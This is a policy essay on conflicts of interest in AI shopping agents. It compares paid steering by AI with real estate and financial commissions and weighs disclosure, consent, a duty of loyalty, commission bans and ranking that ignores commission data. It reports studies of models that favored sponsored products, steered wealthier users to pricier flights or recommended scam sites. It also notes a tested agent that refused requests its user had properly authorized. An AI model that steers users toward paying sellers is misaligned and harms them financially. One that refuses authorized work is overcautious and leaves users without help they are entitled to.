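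An ad can also influence the model itself. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 medical cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled ad raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35 to 47.6 percent. If shopping models react the same way, hiding a user's ads from ChatGPT, as OpenAI does by default, protects the user more than labeling the ads does.

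Sellers can also pay the sites whose pages a model reads. Many review sites earn affiliate commissions, which are payments for sales that begin with a click on their links. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) covers an analysis of 106,758 citations in AI answers. About a quarter of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or other paid ties. The analyst sells article placements and so benefits if such pages seem influential. A citation also doesn't prove that the page changed the recommendation.

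### Biases that nobody paid for

AI agents favor some products even when no seller pays them to. In Allouah and colleagues' simulated store, which displayed eight products in a grid, all the models favored the top row, but Columbia Business School reports that they favored different columns, with GPT-4.1 choosing more often from the left. Agents were also less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" badge and more likely to choose one marked "Overall Pick".

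The badge made AI agents less likely to choose a product, while the labels in the book experiment had little effect on people. A platform could avoid this effect by selling places in the top row without a badge. The model would still choose freely, in a sense, but the seller would have paid for the advantage.

Microsoft researchers found another bias in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' AI agents deal with businesses' AI agents. The customers' agents strongly favored the first offer they received, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by improving its offer. Unlike a listing agent who recommends an early offer, these AI agents had no financial reason to stop looking.

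*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operated websites through the screen, as a person would. Nudges, which are page design features that influence a choice without restricting it, had a large effect on all six. Extra reasoning changed which kinds of nudges worked best but didn't make the agents immune.

A company might also build a model that favors its own products. There is little evidence on this, and the closest test concerns forecasts. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that systems like them would lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied which company the question mentioned. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 percent higher when the company was its maker, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 3.9 percent lower for Google.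 These differences are small and inconsistent, and they are weak evidence of whether a model would recommend its maker's phone or cloud storage.

Some of the agents' own preferences suit users better than a platform's ranking does. When multiple sellers offer the same item on Amazon, its BuyBox algorithm picks the default seller. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared the algorithm's picks with those of AI agents. The agents put more weight on price and ratings, while the BuyBox heavily favored items that Amazon sold or shipped itself. Specific instructions brought the agents' choices closer to what a user wanted.

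These biases also make it harder to test whether payment affects an agent's choices. If the sponsored product is always first on the page, a researcher can't tell whether the agent favors sponsors or the top position. Paired tests avoid this problem, and Salvi and colleagues avoided it by choosing the sponsored books at random.

### Newer models and products in use

The models in the flight and book experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released several newer generations. Maier and colleagues tested two Qwen models from 2026, which recommended the sponsored flight in 73 and 81 percent of trials, more than any other model in their study. Both models are fairly small, so their results don't show how the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would behave.

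A more recent study included a newer Claude model, but it tested for differences between rich and poor users rather than for the effects of sponsorship. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University ran 325,000 experiments on 13 models, using fictional user profiles. The flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income users. Some of the difference could be reasonable personalization, since richer travelers often pay for better flights, but the difference is harder to defend if the user asked for the cheapest flight.

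Most researchers test models directly through a programming interface, with questions they wrote themselves. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that consumers don't use models this way. Consumer products may add their own system prompts, web search and memory of earlier chats, and any of these could strengthen or weaken a bias.

Some recent audits have examined Google's AI Mode. *Google's AI Mode Is Ripping Shoppers Off With Vastly Higher Prices* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a study in which the same items cost 21.6 percent more on average in AI Mode than in Google's ordinary search. *Think AI found the best deal?* (Broderick, 2026) covers research by ProductRise that also suggests AI Mode may not always show the lowest price.

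Higher prices hurt users, but they don't show that a seller paid for the recommendation. AI Mode might favor well-known shops, which often charge more, or rely on outdated prices. An auditor who doesn't know which sellers pay Google can't tell whether payment influenced the recommendation.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and cheaper plans, which is a separate question from whether those ads affect the answers above them.

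AI shopping advice can be bad even when no seller has paid the operator. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky websites in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. Some of these sites sold knockoffs, and others impersonated retailers, including some that had closed. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended shopping there and 9 percent warned the user away.

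## Remedies that keep seller payment: disclosure, consent and a duty of loyalty

Home buyers who don't pay their agent and ChatGPT users who don't pay for a subscription both get help that someone else funds. Lawmakers who want to keep that help cheap can leave seller payment in place and try to limit the harm by requiring the agent to disclose the payment, get the client's consent, or put the client's interests first no matter who pays.

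An agent has less reason to steer a client if the client is likely to notice or if the agent would lose a lot by being caught. Disclosure should make the client more likely to notice steering, and a duty of loyalty should make the agent lose more when the client does. Consent makes the conflict lawful but has neither effect, so it protects only clients who understand the conflict well enough to refuse.

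### When disclosure should work

A client who learns about a commission can give the advice less weight, ask someone else or hire a different agent. Disclosure can also help before anyone reads it, because some advisers will turn down a payment rather than admit to it.

Disclosure can do little about the poor incentives created by an agent's small share of the price. The home seller in the cheap-talk example already knew how slanted the advice was, and following it was still the best choice, so telling that seller about the commission would change nothing.

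Outside the laboratory, disclosure has had its best results with dual agency. After Hawaii and Ontario required agents to explain the conflict in writing, in-house sales became less common and seemed to do clients less harm. A seller who gets such a notice can refuse to let the firm represent the buyer too. A warning that an agent might be steering is harder to act on, because the client has to work out which recommendations the commission changed and by how much.

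### Coin jars and house prices

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) showed this in an experiment with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes that experiment in detail and reports a second one on house prices.

In the first experiment, 147 students played either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer their guesses were to its value. Advisers examined the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for the estimator. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one group the estimator saw a note in large bold type disclosing this.

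The second experiment involved 261 people and four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for an average of about $190,000. Everyone saw a photo, a map and the basic facts. Advisers also saw the tax valuation and recent prices of similar houses. Each adviser kept the same partner for all four rounds. Advisers who had to disclose their incentive copied out the disclosure by hand.

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
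|---|---|---|---|
| Jars: average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Jars: average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Jars: estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: average advice | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: average estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the conflict. Their private estimates of the houses barely differed between groups, so they knew they were inflating the price. Estimators were more suspicious when they knew of the conflict, and in the house experiment they marked the advice down by about $25,600, compared with $11,200 when they didn't know. That difference of roughly $14,400 was too small to offset the rise in the advice, which was more than $19,000.

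Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Some may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect recipients to apply to their advice (strategic exaggeration). Others may feel free to mislead someone who has had fair warning (moral licensing). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later tested both mechanisms.

Listeners also have trouble disregarding the advice. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50 percent too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the figure to mislead them made no significant difference.

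The jar experiment has two weaknesses as evidence. Nearly everyone underestimated the jars, so inflated advice was often closer to the truth. With the conflict disclosed, the average estimate was almost exactly right ($18.14, when the jars averaged $18.16), but individual guesses were further off than without disclosure. The drop in estimators' earnings also fell just short of statistical significance. In the house experiment, which avoids the first problem, the drop in earnings was significant but the rise in the average estimate was not. The experiments are better evidence that disclosure failed to protect people than that it usually harms them.

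Real advisers also have licenses and reputations to lose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add reputation to a coin-jar experiment and still conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse. They also conclude that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

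An AI agent may feel no guilt that disclosure could relieve, but its operator can still exaggerate strategically. An operator that tracks sales would see them fall after adding a "Sponsored" label and could reword recommendations until sales recovered. Training a model to increase sales could change the wording in the same way without anyone deciding to do so. In the Kindle experiment, more than half of the people who saw the labels and a warning still chose a sponsored book.

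### The FTC's test of mortgage disclosures

An accurate disclosure can still mislead people. In 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. Much of this was the yield spread premium, which a lender pays when a borrower takes a loan at an above-market interest rate. Some brokers passed the premium on to borrowers as lower upfront costs, but regulators worried that others kept it.

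Lacko and Pappalardo (2004) tested the proposal for the FTC in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two hypothetical loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, without saying which was which. Three of the five groups saw a disclosure of the broker's premium, and the other two were controls. Direct lenders could earn just as much from a high interest rate, but the proposal didn't require them to disclose those earnings.

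When the broker's loan was cheaper, about 90 percent of the control groups recognized this, compared with 63 to 72 percent of the groups that saw a disclosure. Between 16 and 27 percent of the disclosure groups said they would take the more expensive loan, while almost nobody in the control groups did. When the two loans cost the same, at least 95 percent of the control groups recognized this, but only about half of the disclosure groups did. Most of those who got it wrong thought the direct lender's loan was cheaper.

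People seem to have read the broker's payment as an extra charge. The simplified forms made the disclosure easier to notice than it would be in a stack of mortgage papers, so it would probably have affected real borrowers less. Lacko and Pappalardo recommended clearly showing the cost of the loan instead of the broker's payment.

Shopping assistants could create the same imbalance. Suppose one recommends a $600 dishwasher from an outside seller that pays a commission, and a $640 one from the operator's own warehouse. If only the first is labeled "Sponsored", some users will avoid it and pay $40 more for the other, even though the operator may earn a larger profit on that sale. A fair disclosure rule would cover the operator's own products as well as paid placements.

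### What a label can't show

A label describes a product on the screen, but the agent may already have steered the user by choosing which products to show. Suppose 40 dishwashers fit the user's request and the agent shows three, all from sellers that pay. If each is labeled, the user learns that these sellers pay but not whether any of the other 37 was better.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and $425, and picks the $450 offer because that seller has a deal with the agent's operator. A label on the $450 offer wouldn't reveal the lower price.

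A more useful notice would give the lowest price the agent found for the same item, or the number of suitable products it left out. This is close to what the FTC staff wanted for mortgages, since it draws attention to what the user would pay. It works well for identical goods, but when models differ, the agent still decides which ones are suitable, and users would have to trust its count.

An operator can also restructure a payment to avoid a disclosure rule. If the rule covers commissions, a seller might pay for "data services" instead. Cain warns that disclosure requirements can encourage such avoidance even when it is costly.

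### What a user would have to agree to

Consent matters most for dual agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is a summary of the common law that US courts often follow. Under it, a client's consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the client's judgment. The consent must also cover either a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction that the client could expect the agent to carry out.

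Someone who clicks "I agree" in January can't know which company will sell them a dishwasher in July. A disclosure such as "we may receive compensation from partners" omits the seller and the amount. To decide sensibly, the user would need to know that this seller pays, roughly how much, and what the agent would have recommended without the payment. But an operator that revealed its best unbiased recommendation would have little to gain from the biased one.

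Courts may accept much weaker disclosure, such as a company's terms of use. Judge Robart relied partly on Zillow's terms when he dismissed the home buyers' deception claims. Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that companies that have encouraged users to trust them shouldn't be able to use such terms to escape a duty of loyalty.

Asking for consent before every purchase would be more informative, but users would soon approve the requests without reading them, and the agent would save them less time. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) would therefore reserve such requests for high-stakes actions and sensitive areas such as finance. They also note that users may let agents accept a website's terms for them. The agent could then consent to a seller's conflict of interest on behalf of a user who never saw it.

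### One operator for buyer and seller

ChatGPT already advises shoppers, and OpenAI also lets businesses run their own agents within ChatGPT. Most US states allow a real estate agent to represent both buyer and seller with consent, and price studies disagree about how much harm this does. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) says instead that an agent can't represent both because their aims are irreconcilable.

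With AI agents, the danger depends on whether the price is negotiable. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they would pay up to $700 for a dishwasher, and the same company runs the agent that sets the seller's price. If the seller's agent gets that figure, it can ask for $699. If the seller charges everyone $640, the figure is much less useful to the seller, although the company could still steer the user toward that seller.

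An operator can separate two AI agents more strictly than a brokerage can separate two colleagues who attend the same weekly meeting. It can block one agent from reading the other's conversations and log every attempt. But if the operator trains both agents to increase its revenue, each may still favor a quick sale without learning anything from the other. A reasonable compromise would let one operator serve both buyer and seller at posted prices but not in a negotiation, where its advice on price would not be useful however much it disclosed.

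### The duty of loyalty and its weak enforcement

Under the common law, an agent must act for the client's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. The agent may not secretly take payment from the other side or use the client's information for personal gain. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades stocks using information from a client, which breaches the duty even if the client loses nothing.

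In principle, the duty of loyalty covers every kind of divergence described above, from an agent who pushes a seller to accept too soon to one who hides a low-commission house. In brokerage it seldom has much effect. Barry and colleagues explain that buyers who don't know their agent steered them by commission can't complain, and those who do complain gain little by it. Barry and colleagues know of no Realtor who has faced serious discipline for such steering.

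A lawsuit is also hard to win, because no two houses are exactly alike. Suppose a buyer pays $400,000 for a house and later learns that the agent never mentioned a similar one for $350,000 with a lower commission. If the buyer sues for the $50,000 difference, the agent can usually argue that the cheaper house had a worse location or an older roof.

Barry and colleagues suggest fixed minimum penalties, so that clients needn't prove their exact loss. They also suggest that regulators send test buyers to agents and publicize the results, and that brokerages be liable for steering by their agents.

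They draw some hope from the NASDAQ stock market, where an academic article in the 1990s exposed an anticompetitive pricing practice among dealers. The dealers dropped the practice within three days of newspaper reports about the article, and a class action later recovered more than $1 billion. But stock prices are public, so outsiders could confirm the practice far more easily than they can confirm that an agent hid a house from a buyer.

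### What fiduciary duty did to financial advice

A fiduciary is legally required to act in another person's interest. The best measurements of this duty's effects come from sales of annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer in return for later income. Advisers who sell annuities often earn a commission from the insurer.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used differences in common-law fiduciary duty between US states to measure the duty's effects. They found that the duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities clients bought by 0.25 percentage points a year, or about $250 in the first year on $100,000. It also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16 percent.

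Those two results could both have come from higher fixed costs, such as for lawyers and paperwork. In that case, the duty would have kept some firms away but given the rest no new reason to advise clients well. The economists built a model to separate this effect from a rise in the cost of giving bad advice, and found that the duty had raised both costs. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the advice.

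*Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling high-expense annuities, and sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, and sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52 percent. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, so the drop reflects firms' anticipation of a duty more than years of enforcement.

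A duty of loyalty does little in brokerage but improves financial advice, probably because bad financial advice is easier to prove. An annuity's fees are in writing, so a regulator can compare them with those of a similar product years later, while it is hard to reconstruct which houses an agent could have shown a buyer at the time. Dishwashers are more like annuities, because a model number and a price make two offers easy to compare. The amounts are much smaller, though, and someone who overpaid by $25 is unlikely to hire a lawyer.

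### The law on paid recommendations in late 2026

No US federal law imposes a general duty of loyalty on AI shopping agents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but its 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated claims, such as DoNotPay's promotion of an "AI lawyer". Its endorsement guides call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the guides should in theory cover AI agents, but it isn't clear how regulators will apply them.

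The FTC might also treat hidden steering as unfair. It would have to show that the steering causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Users can hardly avoid the harm of missing a better offer they never saw, and small losses to millions of people can add up to a substantial injury.

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibits traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. It defines ranking broadly enough that the ban could plausibly cover a chatbot's list of products. The Digital Markets Act goes further and bars designated large platforms from favoring their own products. The EU's AI Act offers less protection here because it assigns duties by risk category, and Genasci Smith and colleagues think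 those categories can miss harms such as an agent favoring products whose sellers pay its operator.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading omissions, which can include hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover for breaking such rules, without first going to court. Apart from the EU's ban on self-preferencing, these laws mostly require honesty about payment and don't require an agent to recommend the best product for the user.

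### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would create such a duty in the United States. Warner released a draft on June 29 and has since introduced the bill, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would require large online platforms to admit AI agents that users have authorized. The draft covers platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). An Amazon customer could use their own agent, and if they used Amazon's Alexa instead, Amazon would have to make it act in their interests.

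Under the draft, an agent couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense, and providers would have to register their agents with the FTC. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), agents would also have to keep real-time records of their actions for the user, and nobody could waive these duties. A company therefore couldn't avoid them through consent buried in its terms. The FTC could remove repeat violators from the register.

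Providers would have to take "reasonable measures" to ensure that their agents comply, so one biased recommendation wouldn't necessarily break the law. The required records might not help much in detecting steering. A list of the agent's actions might show that it ordered a $450 item without showing that it had seen the same item for $425.

The part about access matters because a loyal agent can't help its user if sellers can block it. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction*, the court ruled that a user's permission didn't override Amazon's ban on the agent.

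### Who would owe the duty

Software can't pay damages, so a company has to bear the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place it on both the developer that trains the model and the deployer that offers it to users. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that splitting control between developers, hosts and providers makes it unclear who is responsible. In the flight-booking experiment, for example, the booking site's instructions listed the sponsors, but how often the assistant followed those instructions depended on which company's model it used. It would make sense to hold each company responsible for the part it controls.

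Legal scholars disagree about whether a duty of loyalty needs a new law. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it does, because a common-law agency relationship requires the client to control the agent directly, and users don't control the companies behind an AI system. Marks thinks courts can impose the duty now, based on how a company markets its system and how far users rely on it. An agent that only gives advice could still fall under the duty. *Advisors as Fiduciaries* points out that courts already treat some advisers as fiduciaries even when they have no control over a client's money.

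The proposals also differ in how much seller payment they would allow. Marks would prohibit kickbacks. Genasci Smith and colleagues would allow disclosed payments as long as the agent didn't steer users in ways that "materially undermine" their interests. A slightly biased agent would produce mostly small overcharges, which that standard might miss. The Stanford proposal would also start with health care and finance, leaving out most shopping.

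### How large a penalty would have to be

Making an operator repay users' losses wouldn't be enough to deter it from biasing its agent. Over a million sales, the slightly biased agent in the earlier example cost users $2 million and earned its operator $10.2 million. Even if regulators caught the operator every time, it would keep $8.2 million after repaying users.

The penalty has to depend on the operator's gain and on the chance of getting caught:

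penalty > operator's gain ÷ chance of getting caught

If regulators catch one in four such schemes, the penalty must exceed $40.8 million to deter them. The common law already provides part of that penalty, since a court can make a disloyal agent hand over the profit. But a user who lost $2 won't sue, and Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough.

By the same calculation, human brokers are harder to deter. If clients notice steering 1 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed $120,000 to deter a broker who gains $1,200 from it, and that is a lot for one person to pay. Investigators are also more likely to catch steering by AI agents, because evidence of a bias in one company's system can apply to millions of purchases.

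### Objections to a duty for software and free services

Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. Goodman adds that even a willing provider may not be able to fully control its agent, and that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning don't yet exist. Owens and Law reply that companies that can't ensure their agents act in good faith shouldn't release them.

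That reply applies equally to human brokers, since nobody can look inside their heads either. Courts judge brokers by what they do, and could judge an AI agent's operator the same way. Judging loyalty is difficult because the agent often has to guess what the user wants. Greenwood, in *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, imagines a loyal agent that chooses a dishwasher according to the buyer's stated needs and budget. But the buyer may not have said how much they would pay for a quieter machine. Goodman notes that an honest mistake about this can look the same as favoritism.

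In a single purchase, it may be impossible to tell an honest mistake from disloyalty. Over thousands of purchases, though, honest mistakes shouldn't keep increasing whenever a seller raises its commission. A duty that operators could satisfy by avoiding such patterns would be easier to enforce than one that required the best choice every time. Loyal Agents, a project that tests AI agents on 47 scenarios, found that the model it tested sometimes refused requests the user had properly authorized. Strict liability for every mistake could encourage more such refusals, which the narrower duty might avoid.

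Another objection concerns free services funded by advertising. In "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019), the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen responded to a proposal to impose fiduciary duties on digital platforms. They argued that a company that relies on targeted advertising can't be loyal to its users, because its directors also owe duties to shareholders and its revenue depends on exploiting users' attention and data. Marks answers that users often give an AI agent a defined task, which they don't do with platforms such as social networks. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that companies in health care and finance already balance duties to clients against duties to shareholders.

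An agent owes its client a legal duty of loyalty even when someone else pays the agent. Buyer's agents in the United States, for example, owe it to clients who may never have paid them directly. But complying with the duty could cost operators of shopping agents money, and some would probably limit free plans or leave the market. Fewer firms entered the annuity business where the duty applied, and free shopping agents could be more vulnerable, since a company that earns a few dollars per purchase can't easily absorb legal costs.

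## Remedies that change the payment or test for its effects

Britain and the Netherlands both tried disclosure before they banned commissions on financial advice. BEUC (2019), the European consumer organization, quotes the Dutch finance ministry as saying that people who know about a commission don't always shop around for cheaper or less biased advice. British regulators also found little evidence that disclosure helped. Both countries then made clients pay their advisers directly, which removes the conflict of interest.

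### Making the client pay

A client who pays the agent can decide what to reward. Suppose a buyer's agent can close today on a $500,000 home at the asking price, or spend another 20 hours negotiating and get it for $490,000. The agent's own earnings depend on the form of payment:

| Agent's pay | Home sells for $500,000 | Home sells for $490,000 | Agent's gain from negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
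| 1.5% of the price | $7,500 | $7,350 | −$150 |
| Flat fee | $7,500 | $7,500 | $0 |
| $5,500 plus 20% of savings | $5,500 | $7,500 | $2,000 |

A flat fee removes the penalty for getting a lower price, but the agent still earns nothing extra for 20 hours of negotiating and so has a reason to finish quickly. If the fee is due only at closing, the agent also gains by getting the client to buy something. If the agent instead receives 20% of the savings, negotiating a $10,000 reduction pays the agent $2,000, or $100 an hour, and the client keeps $8,000.

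The last row uses the formula

pay = fixed fee + share × (baseline − price)

Here the baseline is the price the client would supposedly have paid without the agent's efforts. Raising the baseline by $10,000 earns the agent as much as cutting the purchase price by $10,000, and is usually easier. If the baseline is the asking price, the agent does best with overpriced homes. If the client paid $490,000 for a home worth $480,000 but listed at $520,000, the agent would earn $11,500 even though the client overpaid by $10,000. An appraiser could set the baseline instead, provided the agent doesn't choose the appraiser.

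A dishwasher has a more reliable baseline, such as the median price of the same model at other shops that day. But that baseline works only after the user has chosen a model. An AI agent paid 20 percent of whatever the user didn't spend from a $700 budget would earn $12 on a quiet $640 machine and $60 on a noisy $400 one.

A flat subscription suits AI agents better than human brokers because the incentive to stop searching early is weaker. The operator still saves money if the agent checks three shops instead of thirty, but the extra checks take only a little computing time, while showing a few more houses takes a broker an afternoon.

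Home buyers often don't have the cash to pay an agent themselves. Barry and colleagues suggest that the buyer negotiate the fee and add it to the offer price. The contract would require the seller to pay the fee out of the sale proceeds. The mortgage can then cover most of the fee, and the seller has no say in its size. REX, a discount brokerage, used this method across the country, and its chief executive said it had caused no trouble with appraisals or lenders.

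### What followed bans on advisers' commissions

Britain's ban took effect at the end of 2012 as part of the Retail Distribution Review, which also raised the qualifications advisers needed. Investment Executive reports that the number of advisers rose by about 4 percent from 35,000 in 2012. According to the *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017.

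Most advice still went to wealthier people, and the average client had more than £150,000 under advice. Of adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 54 percent (about 8.4 million people) had received no formal help with investment decisions in the past year. *Impact of the Comission Ban in the United Kingdom* (2017), by the German consumer federation vzbv, reports that people with less than that tend to think professional advice isn't worth the cost.

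This supports the objection that poorer clients lose out when they have to pay for advice directly, but it doesn't show how many would have received good advice under commissions. The most common reason people gave the FCA for not seeking advice was that they didn't think they needed it. The FCA also found that firms faced little competitive pressure to offer cheaper services or attract less wealthy clients.

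In the Netherlands, a ban on commissions for products such as mortgages took effect in 2013. Market research covered in DutchNews' *Commission ban cuts financial advice fees* (2015) found that home buyers were paying an average of €1,700 for mortgage advice, down from about €3,000 in commissions and fees before the ban. Advisers said their income had fallen by an average of 20 percent. ODISSEI's *Consequences of a ban on commission based financial advice*, which describes a Dutch research project, mentions industry reports that fewer households sought advice. De Jong concludes in *Good financial advice* that the ban did more good than harm, although clients tend to choose the cheapest advice instead of the best.

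Australia banned most new commissions on investment advice in 2013 but let many existing ones continue until 2021. The number of advisers has fallen sharply since 2018. Large banks left the business and the government raised education standards during the same period, so the ban can't explain the whole decline.

It is less clear whether clients' investments did better. *Effects of inducement bans* (2023), a study by the German fund industry association BVI, examined bans that took effect in 2013 and 2014. Households' quarterly returns rose by 0.04 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and people put €84 less into funds each quarter. BVI's members have an interest in keeping commissions.

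BEUC's *The case for banning commissions* (2019) argues that the British and Dutch bans reduced conflicts of interest and encouraged advisers to recommend cheaper products. The consultancy Oxera replies in *Improving consumer engagement with financial services* that two countries' experience can't show what a ban would do elsewhere. On this evidence, a ban can make advice cheaper without destroying the market for it, but it may not make investors noticeably richer.

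The Dutch rules also cover companies that sell their own products. According to the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, these companies must use a cost model to calculate what their advice and distribution cost. Without this requirement, a bank could offer "free" advice and recover the cost through its mortgages, while independent advisers had to charge clients directly. A ban on commissions for AI agents would need a similar rule, because a retailer that runs its own assistant profits from each sale without taking a commission.

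Charging users might exclude fewer people from AI shopping advice than from financial advice, because serving one more user costs little. But a low price may not be enough to attract users. Only 1.3 percent of British adults had used automated financial advice in the year before the FCA's review, partly because people were wary of unfamiliar brands.

### Equal pay and rebates

An operator could accept payments from sellers without having a financial reason to favor any of them if every purchase earned it the same amount. A uniform percentage would still pay it more for expensive products. At 4 percent, a $640 dishwasher earns the operator $25.60 and a $450 one earns $18. A fixed $20 per purchase would remove the difference between sellers that pay, but the operator would still earn $20 more by choosing one of them over a seller that pays nothing. It would also earn nothing if the user decided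 to repair the old machine.

The operator could earn the same from either seller by charging the user $20 whenever the seller doesn't pay. This resembles the agreements home buyers have signed since 2024, in which the buyer makes up any shortfall in the agent's fee. The operator would then have no reason to prefer either seller, but buying from the one that doesn't pay would cost the user $20 more. Small shops that can't afford to pay the operator would lose sales.

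With a full rebate, the operator passes the whole commission to the user and earns its money from a subscription. A $640 dishwasher with a $64 rebate costs the user $576, which makes it a better deal than an equally good one at $600, and the operator gains nothing from either sale.

A partial rebate leaves some bias. In the earlier scoring example, an agent that valued a dollar of the operator's revenue at 50 cents of the user's money would let a user pay up to $105.26 for a product with a 10 percent commission when an equally good one cost $100. If the operator passed on four-fifths of the commission, the user would pay at most about $101.10 after the rebate.

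Rebates have had limited success in home sales. Some states ban them, and buyers who don't pay their agents directly often don't discuss fees. Barry and colleagues add that rebates appear on closing forms, where other agents can see them and retaliate against the agents who gave them. They cite anecdotal evidence that agents offer rebates more readily when competitors are unlikely to notice, such as in non-English advertisements.

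An AI operator depends much less on its competitors' goodwill than a real estate broker does, but sellers may refuse to pay a commission that no longer buys favorable treatment. Some might keep paying because the rebate works as a discount for the user.

### Keeping commissions out of the ranking

A buyer's agent who didn't know the commission offered on each house couldn't steer clients toward houses with higher commissions. Barry and colleagues think that hiding this information from agents would lower commissions, but doubt that it is practical. The MLS works by assuring agents that they will be paid for bringing a buyer, which means telling them how much. The 2024 settlement removed commission offers from the MLS, but NAR's president, Kevin Sears, predicted that members would "figure out how to efficiently communicate the information."

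Software doesn't need to know its pay before it starts work. An operator could build a ranking system without commission data in four stages:

1. A catalogue service collects every product that meets a published standard, whether or not the seller pays.
2. A filter removes commission rates, "Sponsored" badges and the codes in links that identify who earns a commission.
3. The ranking system orders the products by how well they fit the user's request, using facts such as price, noise and delivery time, and saves the result.
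4. A separate billing system checks which sellers pay and adds the commission codes to the links.

OpenAI already says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that other assistants' official documentation mostly describes a similar separation, but outsiders would still have to check whether the products work as described.

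Paid products can also reach an agent through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) studied tools available through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other services. It found evidence of advertising on only 0.57 percent of 101,363 open MCP servers. But about 65 percent of the ad links hid where they led, and just 9.3 percent of the ads examined had an explicit sponsored label, so a filter that relied on labels would miss most of them.

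Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard tag to each paid item, listing the advertiser, the reason the item was selected and the link's destination. The user's app could display this information regardless of what the model wrote. An operator could also use the tag to hide the payment from the model until the model had made its choice.

### How the bias could return

Training on revenue could still teach the model to favor the brands that pay, and the filter would then have nothing to remove.

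Ordinary business experiments could have the same effect. A company might try two versions of its agent and keep the one that sells more. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that this kind of test can't show whether an agent sells more because it finds better matches or because it pushes worse ones. For the ranking to stay neutral, the operator would have to keep revenue out of its decisions about which model to train and release.

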